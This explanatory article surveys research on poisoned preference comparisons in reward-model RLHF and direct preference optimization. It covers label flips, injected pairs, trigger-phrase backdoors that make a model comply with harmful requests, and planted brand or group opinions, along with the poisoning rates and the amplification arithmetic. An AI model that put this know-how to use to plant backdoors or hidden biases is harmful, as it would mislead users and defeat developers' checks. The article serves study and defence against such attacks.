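# Poisoned preference comparisons in reward-model RLHF and in direct preference optimization

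## How comparison labels train a language model by two routes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. It comes after pretraining on large amounts of text and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. The judgments are usually comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks the better one. Hired annotators supply many of these labels. Others come from users of chat products, other AI models, or public collections. An attacker with access to any of these sources can plant false comparisons to change how the trained model behaves.

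Developers use comparisons to train a language model by two routes. In the older route, they first fit a reward model, a separate network that scores each answer, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well, usually with a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). In the newer route, direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Researchers have poisoned models trained by both routes, but they disagree about whether the reward model filters out planted labels or amplifies them. Their estimates of the share of the data an attacker must control range from 0.5% to more than 5%.

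### From one label to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives a typical prompt that asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. Suppose answer A lists five concrete ideas, while answer B offers two and then turns to the job market. An annotator marks A as better, and the dataset now holds a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. The simplest poisoned version of this comparison keeps the same text but swaps A and B, so that B is recorded as the preferred answer.

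Annotators often rank more than two answers at a time. Ouyang and colleagues showed theirs between four and nine, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons, so one dishonest ranking can put dozens of false labels into the data. Honest labels are noisy too, as annotators on that project agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

Both routes rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of someone preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

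$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two answers have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be preferred. If the first answer's reward is higher by 1, it is preferred in 73% of judgments, and if it is higher by 2, in 88%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

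Nobody can observe $r$ directly. Developers therefore train a network $r_\phi$ to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

averaged over the dataset. Each comparison pushes the score of its preferred answer up and the score of its rejected answer down. A swapped label pushes the other way.

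How much a swapped label matters depends on the labels around it. If a dataset repeats the comparison between A and B many times, with a share $q$ of the labels flipped to favor B and the rest favoring A, the loss is smallest when the gap between their scores equals $\log\frac{1-q}{q}$. The gap is 5.3 in favor of A with 0.5% of the labels flipped, and still 2.9 with 5% flipped. It shrinks to zero only at 50%, beyond which the reward model scores B higher. Real datasets do not repeat a single pair like this, but a reward model gives similar scores to similar answers, so the arithmetic holds roughly for groups of similar comparisons.

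### Training the policy against the scores

The next step on the reward-model route changes the language model itself. In this setting researchers call it the policy and write it $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of answer $y$ given prompt $x$. PPO looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

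The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model after SFT. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty, so a lower β permits larger moves. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because a policy optimized too hard against a learned score ends up exploiting the score's errors.

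The expression $y \sim \pi$ means that the policy trains on answers it writes itself. The policy samples an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes high-scoring answers more probable. This stage uses no human labels. Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts with human rankings, then ran PPO on about 31,000 prompts without labels. An attacker who can corrupt only comparisons therefore affects the policy only indirectly, through the reward model. Rando and Tramèr (2023) explain in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* that their attacker can influence which prompts appear during PPO, but can neither choose the answers nor label them.

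Some studies replace PPO with a simpler optimizer, best-of-N. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) sampled 32 answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest score, and trained the model to imitate the kept answers. They ran this cycle three times. Best-of-N has no explicit β, but as with PPO, the reward model can only select among answers that the policy has already produced.

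### Leaving out the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the observation that the PPO objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, a little algebra turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big), \qquad \text{where} \quad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

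The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its best value, zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy's probability for each answer is therefore the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which is infeasible to compute, so the formula was of little direct use to people training language models.

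The second step is to solve the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The third is to put this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss. The loss contains only the gap between two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards include the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so the troublesome term cancels. What remains of each reward, once the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, takes the place of $\pi^*$, is the quantity $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward. With $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ as its symbol, the DPO loss is

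$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Direct preference optimization uses the same loss that trains a reward model, but with an implicit reward in place of a score from a separate network. An answer has a high implicit reward if the policy is much more likely than the reference model to give it.

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that every reward function the Bradley-Terry model allows can be written as an implicit reward of this form, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt and affects neither the preferences nor the best policy. In theory, then, both routes reach the same policy from the same comparisons, whether the labels are true or false. Manning's textbook chapter *Direct-alignment algorithms* accordingly presents DPO and its relatives as ways of solving the usual RLHF problem on the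 same data.

The equivalence holds at the optimum, but real training runs stop short of it. DPO and PPO also train on different answers. DPO adjusts the probabilities of the two answers in each comparison, whether or not the policy would generate them, and it never samples from the policy. PPO trains only on answers the policy generates, and it can use prompts that have no comparisons.

### What an attacker changes

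*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes two main ways to corrupt comparisons. In a label flip, the attacker swaps the preferred and rejected answers in existing comparisons, so the dataset stays the same size. In an injection, the attacker adds new comparisons and can also choose their text. Baumgärtner and colleagues injected pairs in which the preferred answer mentioned a chosen company or group in a favorable or unfavorable tone, often paired with an answer that real annotators had rejected. Many of these preferred answers were good apart from the mention, which makes them hard to spot.

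Neither kind behaves like ordinary annotation error, which falls on all sorts of prompts and partly cancels out. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), by the same three researchers, describes an attacker who picks at most $K$ of $N$ comparisons and flips only those to steer the policy toward a target. The effects of these flips add up because they all push toward the same target.

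*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) defines the injection problem for both reward-model pipelines and DPO. The attacker starts with a clean dataset and a target policy, and looks for the smallest set of comparisons to add so that a learner trained on the combined data ends up within a distance ε of the target. By this measure, one route is easier to poison than the other if fewer added comparisons bring its learner within the same ε.

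Flips and injections can both be done with or without a trigger, a phrase planted in the prompt. Rando and Tramèr added a trigger to a subset of prompts and swapped the labels on those comparisons, so that the harmful answer was labeled as the better one. If such an attack works, the model has a backdoor, meaning it behaves normally until a user includes the phrase. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, tried label flips under DPO with and without a trigger. Baumgärtner and colleagues used no trigger and tried to shift the model's answers to prompts in general.

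### The overall rate and the local rate

A poisoning rate that is low across a whole dataset can be 100% among the comparisons that contain a trigger. Rando and Tramèr, and later Pathmanathan and colleagues, worked with a part of Anthropic's public preference data that holds 42,537 comparisons, so a poisoning rate of 0.5% is about 212 comparisons. If the trigger is a phrase that honest annotators never write, only those 212 comparisons contain it, and all of them carry a false label. The other 42,325 comparisons contain no direct evidence about which answer is better when the phrase is present.

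In the formula for the best gap, $q$ is therefore 1 for the triggered group, and the loss keeps falling as the gap in favor of the wrong answer widens. If the attacker instead scatters the same 212 flips over ordinary prompts, the local rate is also about 0.5%, and honest comparisons outnumber false ones by roughly 200 to 1 everywhere. In an intermediate case, where the trigger is a common phrase that also appears in 850 honest prompts, the local rate would be 212 out of 1,062, or 20%, and the loss would again be smallest when the gap favors the honest answer.

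Experiments support this. In the DPO runs of Pathmanathan and colleagues, randomly chosen flips with a trigger did more damage than flips without one, even when the researchers chose the triggerless flips for their influence on training. For triggerless attacks, they compare poisoning 25% and 50% of the dataset, the range in which the honest majority should disappear according to the Bradley-Terry arithmetic. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports an even larger difference in a related setting, where the SFT examples are poisoned and ordinary reinforcement learning follows. On Qwen3-8B, the attack succeeded with 40 to 45 poisoned examples when it used a trigger, but needed about 3,000 without one. The paper's hypothesis is that the triggered attack has little existing behavior to overcome because few training prompts contain the trigger.

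A local rate of 100% does not guarantee full control, because a reward model applies to triggered prompts much of what it has learned from other prompts. Rando and Tramèr measured this by adding the trigger to held-out comparisons and counting how often the reward model still gave the higher score to the answer that honest annotators preferred. Their 7-billion-parameter reward model did so in 73.3% of comparisons without poisoning, 42.5% with 0.5% of the training comparisons (212) poisoned, and 27.2% with 10% poisoned. The local rate was 100% in both poisoned datasets, so the further drop came from having more poisoned comparisons. A reward model that was right 74% of the time on clean prompts and reversed every judgment under the trigger would score 26%, so the 212 poisoned comparisons caused about two thirds of the drop that a complete reversal would cause. Accuracy on clean prompts stayed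 at 74% to 75% throughout, so a developer who ran only the standard test would not have detected the poisoning.

The poisoning rate also depends on which dataset is the denominator. In one experiment by Baumgärtner and colleagues, the injected pairs made up 1% of the comparisons. The planted answers were also added to the SFT data, where they made up 5.1% of the examples. Either figure could be reported as the attack's poisoning rate.

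### Three measures of damage

Reward-model accuracy on triggered pairs is the first measure the evidence depends on. It shows the effect of poisoning partway through the reward-model route, before the policy is optimized. Baumgärtner and colleagues used no trigger, so they instead measured how often the reward model scored a planted answer above a good honest one. On one of their two datasets, a clean reward model did so in 14% to 31% of cases, depending on the tone of the planted answers, and a poisoned one in 80% to 95%.

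The attack success rate looks at the end of the route. It is the share of test prompts on which the final policy does what the attacker wanted, and Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, define it as

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{eval}}}\big[\pi_{\text{final}}(\mathcal{T}(x)) \in \mathcal{B}\big],$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ adds the trigger to the prompt and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of unwanted behaviors. Someone has to decide what belongs in $\mathcal{B}$. Sanderson and colleagues read the answers themselves and counted harmful compliance. Baumgärtner and colleagues had another language model judge the tone of each mention. They called an attack successful if the share of wanted answers rose over the rounds of best-of-N and reached at least 10%, which is a much lower bar than the near-100% rates that appear elsewhere in the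 literature.

DPO has no separate reward model to test, but researchers can check whether the policy gives the planted answer a higher probability than the honest one. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports both this ranking and the attack success rate for DPO with 10% of the comparisons poisoned. The trained models gave the planted answer the higher probability on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but the attack success rate on new prompts was only 30% for a Pythia model and 7% for a Qwen model. Reporting only the ranking would have made the attack look almost completely successful.

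The remaining measure is a score from a clean reward model, which the researchers trained on unpoisoned comparisons and use only as a judge. Rando and Tramèr had the policy answer each of 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. They removed the trigger before scoring the answers, so any difference in score came from the answers. Pathmanathan and colleagues used the difference between the two scores as a "poison score" on 200 prompts, and also had GPT-4 rate harmfulness from 1 to 5.

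These scores can show a small shift that a yes-or-no count would miss, but they are harder to interpret. Rewards have no natural zero, and separately trained reward models may use different scales, so a two-point drop in one study may not equal a two-point drop in another. A policy that is slightly worse on every prompt can also have the same average score as one that is much worse on a few.

### Where the routes can differ

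In reward-model RLHF, honest comparisons on similar prompts can partly offset a false label while the reward model is being trained. Any remaining influence distorts the reward model's scores. A distorted score can change the policy only when the policy generates an answer that receives it, and later rounds of optimization then build on that change. In DPO, the label acts directly on the policy through the two fixed answers in the comparison, and it affects other prompts only through generalization. The penalty β limits how far the policy moves in both cases, but it enters the two procedures at different places.

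## The case that the reward model and PPO filter out poison

The main evidence that some poison in the comparisons fails to reach the policy in reward-model RLHF comes from Rando and Tramèr, who found the reward model easy to corrupt but the policy surprisingly hard to change. They concluded that PPO is much more robust to poisoning than reward-model training or supervised fine-tuning. They did not test DPO, so their results don't show whether it would filter out less poison.

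### How the experiment worked

Rando and Tramèr assumed that the attacker is an annotator who writes the harmful prompts and labels the answers. The attacker wants to create a universal backdoor that makes the model comply with any harmful request when the trigger is in the prompt, even on subjects that the poisoned comparisons didn't cover.

To simulate this, Rando and Tramèr poisoned between 0.5% and 10% of the harmless-base comparisons, the part of Anthropic's data in which annotators had marked the less harmful answer as better. In most runs they picked the comparisons at random. They used the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, an open-weight model family from Meta, and trained both reward models and policies from each version after SFT. To save computing, they trained all the policies, including the 13B ones, against 7B reward models. They ran PPO for one epoch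 (one pass through the data) on the same prompts used to train the reward model, including the triggers.

They tested the reward models on about 2,200 held-out comparisons. To test the policies, they used a clean reward model to score triggered and untriggered answers on the 224 test prompts, then looked for a gap between the two sets of scores. They set no numerical cut-off and reported no attack success rate, so a backdoor counts as "successful" in their results if triggered answers score visibly lower than untriggered ones.

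### The reward model fails at 0.5%, the policy at 5%

The table shows reward-model accuracy on triggered pairs. In the "most harmful" column, the attacker poisons only the pairs with the largest difference in harmfulness, and in the "one topic" column, only prompts about murder.

| Comparisons poisoned | 7B, random | 7B, most harmful | 7B, one topic | 13B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | – | – | 76.3% |
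| 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% | 54.4% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 43.7% | 36.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 29.1% | 28.2% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.1% | 29.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 26.9% | – | 28.4% |

At a 0.5% poisoning rate, the 7B reward model already scored the wrong answer higher on most triggered pairs, and the 13B model was no more resistant. Six other triggers, ranging from a single character to a long invented word, gave similar results.

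Accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, so Rando and Tramèr also looked at the gap between the two scores. As the poisoning rate rose, the pairs that the reward model ranked by the widest margins without the trigger were increasingly ranked wrongly, also by wide margins, when the trigger was present. More poison therefore strengthened the reversal even where accuracy had almost stopped falling.

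After one epoch of PPO, however, policies of both sizes showed the backdoor only when 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,130, were poisoned, and it became more pronounced at 10%. In the sample answers that Rando and Tramèr published, the policies trained with 4% poisoning still refused or evaded harmful requests that contained the trigger. At 5%, the 13B policy complied with many of them.

The reward model hardly changed when the poisoning rate rose from 4% to 5%. Its accuracy on triggered pairs fell from 30.4% to 28.2%, a difference not much larger than sampling error on a test of this size. Both figures are close to the 26% that a complete reversal would produce. The reward model had therefore already learned most of what the attacker wanted at 4%, but the policy still did not follow it. The size of the score gaps may have mattered, but the reward model clearly did not screen out the false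 labels, so any filtering happens between the reward model and the policy.

An attacker could not count on a strong backdoor at 5% either. When Rando and Tramèr organized a competition to find hidden triggers, they wanted "strong backdoors in all models" and poisoned 25% of the data. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes the five resulting LLaMA-2 7B models, each with its own trigger. A clean reward model gave the models' answers to ordinary prompts average scores between 1.9 and 3.3. The triggers lowered these averages to between −5.1 and −12.1, far more than random strings did. The wide spread at a single poisoning rate suggests that the rate alone does not determine a backdoor's strength.

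### Why the policy might not follow the reward model

Rando and Tramèr's main explanation is that the attacker loses direct control once PPO starts. In SFT, an attacker who can plant examples writes the harmful answer, and the model learns to imitate it. In PPO, the policy has to generate a harmful answer before the reward model can give it a high score.

With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the policy also has few chances to produce a harmful answer and be rewarded for it, because one epoch contains only 212 triggered prompts. On all other prompts, the reward model favors harmless answers, and the policy may well learn to answer triggered prompts harmlessly too. With 5% poisoned, there are ten times as many triggered prompts.

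Raising the poisoning rate both strengthens the reversal in the reward model and increases the share of PPO prompts that contain the trigger. Rando and Tramèr mention both effects but did not vary them separately. A useful test would pair a reward model trained on 5% poisoned comparisons with PPO prompts of which only 0.5% contain the trigger, then swap the two rates. Without that test, a developer cannot tell from the 5% threshold whether to worry more about the comparisons or the PPO prompts.

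As their other explanation, they hypothesize that RLHF already copes with unreliable labels. Annotators often disagree, so a method that works at all must tolerate many errors, and it may tolerate planted ones too. The premise is plausible. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels at 39% in HH-RLHF, the larger Anthropic collection that includes the harmless-base data. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), randomly corrupting 25% of a reward model's training labels lowered its average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, only from 84.3% to 80.4%.

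This tolerance seems less likely to stop a triggered attack, because the false labels do not cancel out. It did not protect the reward model from 212 consistently flipped labels, so it would have to protect the policy during PPO, which uses no human labels.

Some evidence also suggests that PPO does not repair a reward model's mistakes. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) compares PPO against a clean reward model with PPO against one trained on data with 30% of the labels randomly flipped. The policy's win rate was 74.3% with the clean reward model and 48.7% with the noisy one. In simulated runs judged by a separate reward model, answer quality under the noisy reward model declined late in training. The comparison used far more flips than Rando and Tramèr did, and no trigger, so it does not show what happens at 3% or 4%. Still, the attacker's lack of control over the answers is a more convincing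 explanation than the idea that PPO discards the reward model's errors.

### What changes the result at 3%

One epoch of PPO did not produce a universal backdoor when 3% of the comparisons were poisoned. Rando and Tramèr used this rate to test what would make the attack succeed in a 7B policy.

A second epoch of PPO was enough to produce the backdoor, although it was weaker than the one at 5% poisoning. This is probably the most important of their ablations (experiments that change one part of the setup), because it lengthened the policy's training without changing the poisoned data. After the first epoch, the reward model was still poisoned, but the policy had not yet learned to exploit it. At this poisoning rate, the protection therefore depends partly on when the developer stops training, which developers usually decide for other reasons.

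Rando and Tramèr concluded instead that the poisoning rate matters more than the absolute number of poisoned prompts seen in training. Two passes at a 3% poisoning rate gave PPO about 2,550 encounters with triggered prompts, more than the 2,130 in one pass at 5%, yet the backdoor was weaker. But it could also have been weaker because the second pass repeated the same prompts, or because the reward model at 3% was less thoroughly poisoned, with 38.2% accuracy on triggered pairs instead of 28.2%.

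Developers may use much larger datasets than Rando and Tramèr did, so it matters whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned comparisons or on their share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that in supervised fine-tuning of GPT-3.5-Turbo, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of clean data made little difference. If PPO worked the same way, the 2,130 poisoned comparisons in Rando and Tramèr's 5% run might also be enough in a dataset of one million, where they would make up only about 0.2%. The finding may not carry over to PPO, since a poisoned fine-tuning example contains the harmful answer and a triggered PPO prompt does not.

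Restricting the attack to one topic also worked with 3% poisoning. The policy gave harmful answers to triggered prompts about murder, but the behavior spread only a little to other harmful subjects. The policy probably had less to learn, because all the triggered prompts it saw during PPO concerned the same subject. A more accurate reversal in the reward model is unlikely to be the whole reason, since the single-topic reward model scored 30.2% on triggered pairs at 3%, almost the same as the randomly poisoned one at 4%, which did not lead to a universal backdoor. The 5% threshold therefore applies to an attacker who wants the trigger to work on all topics, while an attacker with a narrower aim needs less poisoned data.

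Choosing the most harmful pairs made little difference to the reward model. It was slightly less effective than random selection at a 0.5% poisoning rate and about as effective from 4% upward. At 3% it did better, lowering accuracy on triggered pairs to 29.0%, compared with 38.2% for random selection. But random selection lowered the 13B reward model's accuracy to 29.5% at the same rate, so the 38.2% may just come from an unusually weak run. This fits the rest of the evidence, since an attacker gains little from better-chosen false labels when randomly chosen ones already fool the reward model.

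Rando and Tramèr also tried adding comparisons about helpfulness. They suspected that training only for harmlessness might teach the policy to abstain from answering, which could hide a backdoor. The extra data did not help the backdoor spread.

### Assumptions behind the 5% threshold

The experiment favored the attacker in two ways. First, the reward model and PPO used the same prompts, so every planted trigger appeared again during policy training. A developer who draws PPO prompts from a separate, trusted source might remove most of those appearances. Second, Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checks the labels for manipulation. They defend both assumptions as consistent with the procedure Anthropic described for this dataset, and they add that a developer cannot simply delete harmful prompts, because safety training needs them.

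Another limitation is that the answers in the comparisons came from Anthropic's earlier models, not from the LLaMA-2 models under attack. The attacker therefore could not pick prompts that suited the target model, or reward harmful answers it was already likely to give. Both might be possible in a live project, where annotators judge the current model's own answers. Rando and Tramèr say only that the attack's dynamics might differ, but the difference is a reason to doubt that 5% is a safe lower bound.

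A more basic problem is that Rando and Tramèr trained their starting models with SFT on the preferred answers from the poisoned dataset, which include the harmful answers from the poisoned comparisons. The policies had therefore been trained to imitate some harmful answers to triggered prompts before PPO began. The main explanation for PPO's robustness is that the attacker has no direct influence over the policy's answers, but SFT gave the attacker some. SFT on the poisoned data did not by itself create a backdoor that worked on new prompts, but it may have made harmful answers easier for PPO to find.

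In a footnote, Rando and Tramèr say that they included the poisoned data in SFT for simplicity and that the attack also works with benign SFT data, but they give no figures for this. Sanderson and colleagues later found that the attack had almost no success when they poisoned only the reward-model and PPO data, even at a rate of 5%. If this later result is more typical, an attacker who controls only comparisons would need to poison more than 5% of them, and the filter would be stronger than Rando and Tramèr estimated.

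Rando and Tramèr's claim that the attack leaves behavior on clean prompts intact also needs qualifying. The average harmlessness score stayed level, but a policy can score well on harmlessness by saying almost nothing. In the published samples, both policies trained with 10% poisoning answered many clean prompts with three dots. In *bi-GRPO*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the released 7B model without the trigger and got mostly empty answers on four of five prompt sets. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their pipeline was brittle and sometimes produced useless text, even after they added examples of such text to the reward model's training data as rejected answers and adjusted the KL penalty. A developer reading the answers would probably have noticed a problem with the 10% models.

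### Later evidence on the gap

Sanderson and colleagues ran the closest later experiment, using the same harmless-base data with newer models, Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. Their near-zero result for reward-model poisoning supports the view that the policy is hard to poison this way. However, they did not report how their reward models ranked triggered pairs, so it is unclear whether the poison failed during PPO, as in Rando and Tramèr's runs, or never took hold in the reward model.

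A developer cannot infer from a small loss in a reward model's overall accuracy that a policy trained against it will be safe. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, considered a dishonest training platform that flips labels only on comparisons involving hate speech, without any trigger. When they flipped every such comparison, the accuracy of a small reward model based on DistilBERT fell from 65.7% to 59.1%, and that of one based on GPT-2 fell from 66.7% to 63.4%. They report that PPO against manipulated reward models still steered language models toward the unwanted behavior on the targeted subjects. This is consistent with Rando and Tramèr, whose reward models also kept their accuracy on clean pairs.

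A model trained without PPO can also learn to prefer an answer but remain unlikely to write it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, DPO models learned to prefer planted answers with a negative stance toward AI, but usually did not express that stance on new prompts. That paper tested preferences on training pairs, whereas Rando and Tramèr used held-out pairs, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, some of the weakening of the poison that Rando and Tramèr attribute to PPO may come from this more general difficulty.

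## The case that optimizing a reward amplifies poison

Baumgärtner and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Rando and Tramèr. They wrote that reinforcement learning "effectively amplifies the poisonous pattern", because most of their policies produced the planted behavior increasingly often as training against a poisoned reward model continued.

"Amplifies" here means only that the behavior is more common after optimization than in the starting model. This does not imply that a reward model passes on more damage than DPO would, and Baumgärtner and colleagues did not train any DPO models.

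### Planting opinions about six names

Baumgärtner and colleagues ran 24 attacks, trying to plant a favorable and an unfavorable opinion of each of six names (Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell) using each of two datasets. PaLM 2, a Google language model, wrote the planted answers by reworking good existing ones. One planted answer gives sensible advice about wrinkles, then ends with a remark about how long Coca-Cola has been preventing thirst.

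One dataset was Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which has about 349,000 comparisons derived from Reddit votes. The attack added 3,500 pairs to it, or 1%. The other was the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, which has about 44,000 comparisons. The attack added 2,000 pairs there, or 4.6%. Some of the added pairs paired a favorable mention with an unfavorable one, so that the reward model would learn the tone as well as the name.

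Both models came from FLAN-T5, Google's family of open-weight language models. The reward model had 3 billion parameters and the policy had 11 billion. The policy first went through SFT on the preferred answers, including the planted ones, and then three rounds of best-of-32.

On HH-RLHF, the poisoned reward models preferred planted answers to good ones in 95.2% of pairs for favorable mentions and 80.4% for unfavorable ones, averaged over the six names. The SHP averages fell between these two figures, but clean reward models already chose the planted answer in about 65% of SHP pairs, so poisoning raised the rate there by less than the averages alone suggest.

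Of the 24 attacks, 18 met the researchers' criterion for success. Favorable mentions were much easier to plant than unfavorable ones, with 11 of 12 attacks succeeding compared with 7 of 12. In nine of the favorable attacks, the top-ranked answer contained the planted opinion on at least 95% of test prompts after the third round.

### How selection multiplies a rare answer

Suppose the policy gives a planted answer with probability $p$, and the reward model always ranks planted answers first. Best-of-32 then keeps a planted answer unless all 32 samples are honest, which gives a chance of

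$$1-(1-p)^{32}.$$

This is 3% when $p$ is 0.1%, 28% when $p$ is 1%, and 82% when $p$ is 5.3%. If the policy then learns to imitate the kept answers exactly, the result becomes $p$ in the next round. A planted answer that starts at 0.1% would reach 3% after one round, 64% after two and practically 100% after three. One that starts at zero would stay at zero, however high the reward model scores it.

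The table compares the calculated ceiling for the first round with the results of six of the 24 attacks. The percentages from "After SFT" onward are the shares of answers that express the planted opinion.

| Attack | Reward model favors planted answer | After SFT | Ceiling for round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, favorable, HH-RLHF | 94.1% | 11.6% | 98% | 72.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
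| Refugees, favorable, HH-RLHF | 95.4% | 3.1% | 63% | 20.2% | 78.6% | 99.7% |
| Planned Parenthood, unfavorable, HH-RLHF | 91.9% | 2.4% | 54% | 10.9% | 43.2% | 75.2% |
| Coca-Cola, unfavorable, HH-RLHF | 71.4% | 0.8% | 23% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| Coca-Cola, favorable, SHP | 94.0% | 3.2% | 65% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| Shell, unfavorable, SHP | 91.6% | 5.3% | 82% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

All six attacks fell short of the ceiling in the first round, some by a very wide margin. One reason is that a planted answer has to beat every other sample, while the reward-model test compares it with a single honest answer. If a planted answer wins 94% of such pairs, its chance of beating 31 honest rivals could be anywhere from 15%, if the comparisons are independent, to 94%, if the same planted answers win every time. With a reward model that favors planted answers in 82.8% of pairs, the low figure is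 0.3%.

A more general result comes from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, who studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer shows some behavior and 0 if it doesn't, and let $U(y)$ be the share of the policy's answers that score no higher than $y$. They proved that best-of-N changes the frequency of the behavior by exactly

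$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g(y),\,U(y)^{N-1}\big).$$

With 32 samples, the exponent is 31, so almost all the weight falls on the top of the score distribution. Selection makes an answer more common only if it outscores roughly 89% of the policy's samples. Planted answers that score well but fall below that threshold therefore become rarer. An answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 23 times more common.

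This may have happened with Shell on SHP, where the planted opinion was less common after three rounds than before. The reward model favored the planted answers in 91.6% of test pairs, but PaLM 2 had written those answers, and the policy's own attempts at the same opinion may have been clumsier and scored lower.

For the objective with a KL penalty, which PPO tries to maximize, the result of Shapira and colleagues can be rearranged into a statement about odds. If $p'$ is the frequency of the behavior under the best policy, then

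$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid g=1\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid g=0\big]},$$

where both averages are over the reference model's answers to the prompt. If every planted answer scores 2 points above every honest one and β is 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of about 55. A behavior that starts at 1% then reaches 36%, and one that starts at 0.1% reaches 5%. DPO has the same best policy in theory, so the formula alone gives no reason to think that the reward-model route is worse.

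### The 5.3% and 82.8% thresholds

Baumgärtner and colleagues found that every attack succeeded when the SFT model already produced the planted opinion more than 5.3% of the time. They also concluded that, for an attack to succeed, the reward model has to score the planted answer above a good one in at least 82.8% of pairs.

In their experiments, all 12 attacks that started above 5.3% succeeded, but so did 6 of the 12 that started at or below it, including one that started at 0.8%. A developer should therefore not assume that an attack starting at or below 5.3% will fail.

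It is also unclear what the 5.3% measures. Baumgärtner and colleagues describe it as the rate at which the SFT model samples the planted opinion, but they describe the same series of results as the share of prompts whose top-ranked answer contains it. The second description seems more likely to be right, because planted answers made up 2.3% of the SFT data on HH-RLHF and 5.1% on SHP, yet the reported rates after SFT reached up to 13.9% and 31.1%. Rates that high are hard to explain without some selection among the sampled answers. If the second description is right, the models sampled the opinion less often than 5.3% suggests, and amplification can start from an even rarer behavior. The first-round ceilings hold under either description, because the policy imitates the answers selected in one round before the next begins.

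The 82.8% figure is closer to a true minimum. Four attacks had weaker reward models, and only one of them succeeded, reaching 11.2% after three rounds. Of the 20 attacks with reward models at or above 82.8%, 3 still failed, all on SHP.

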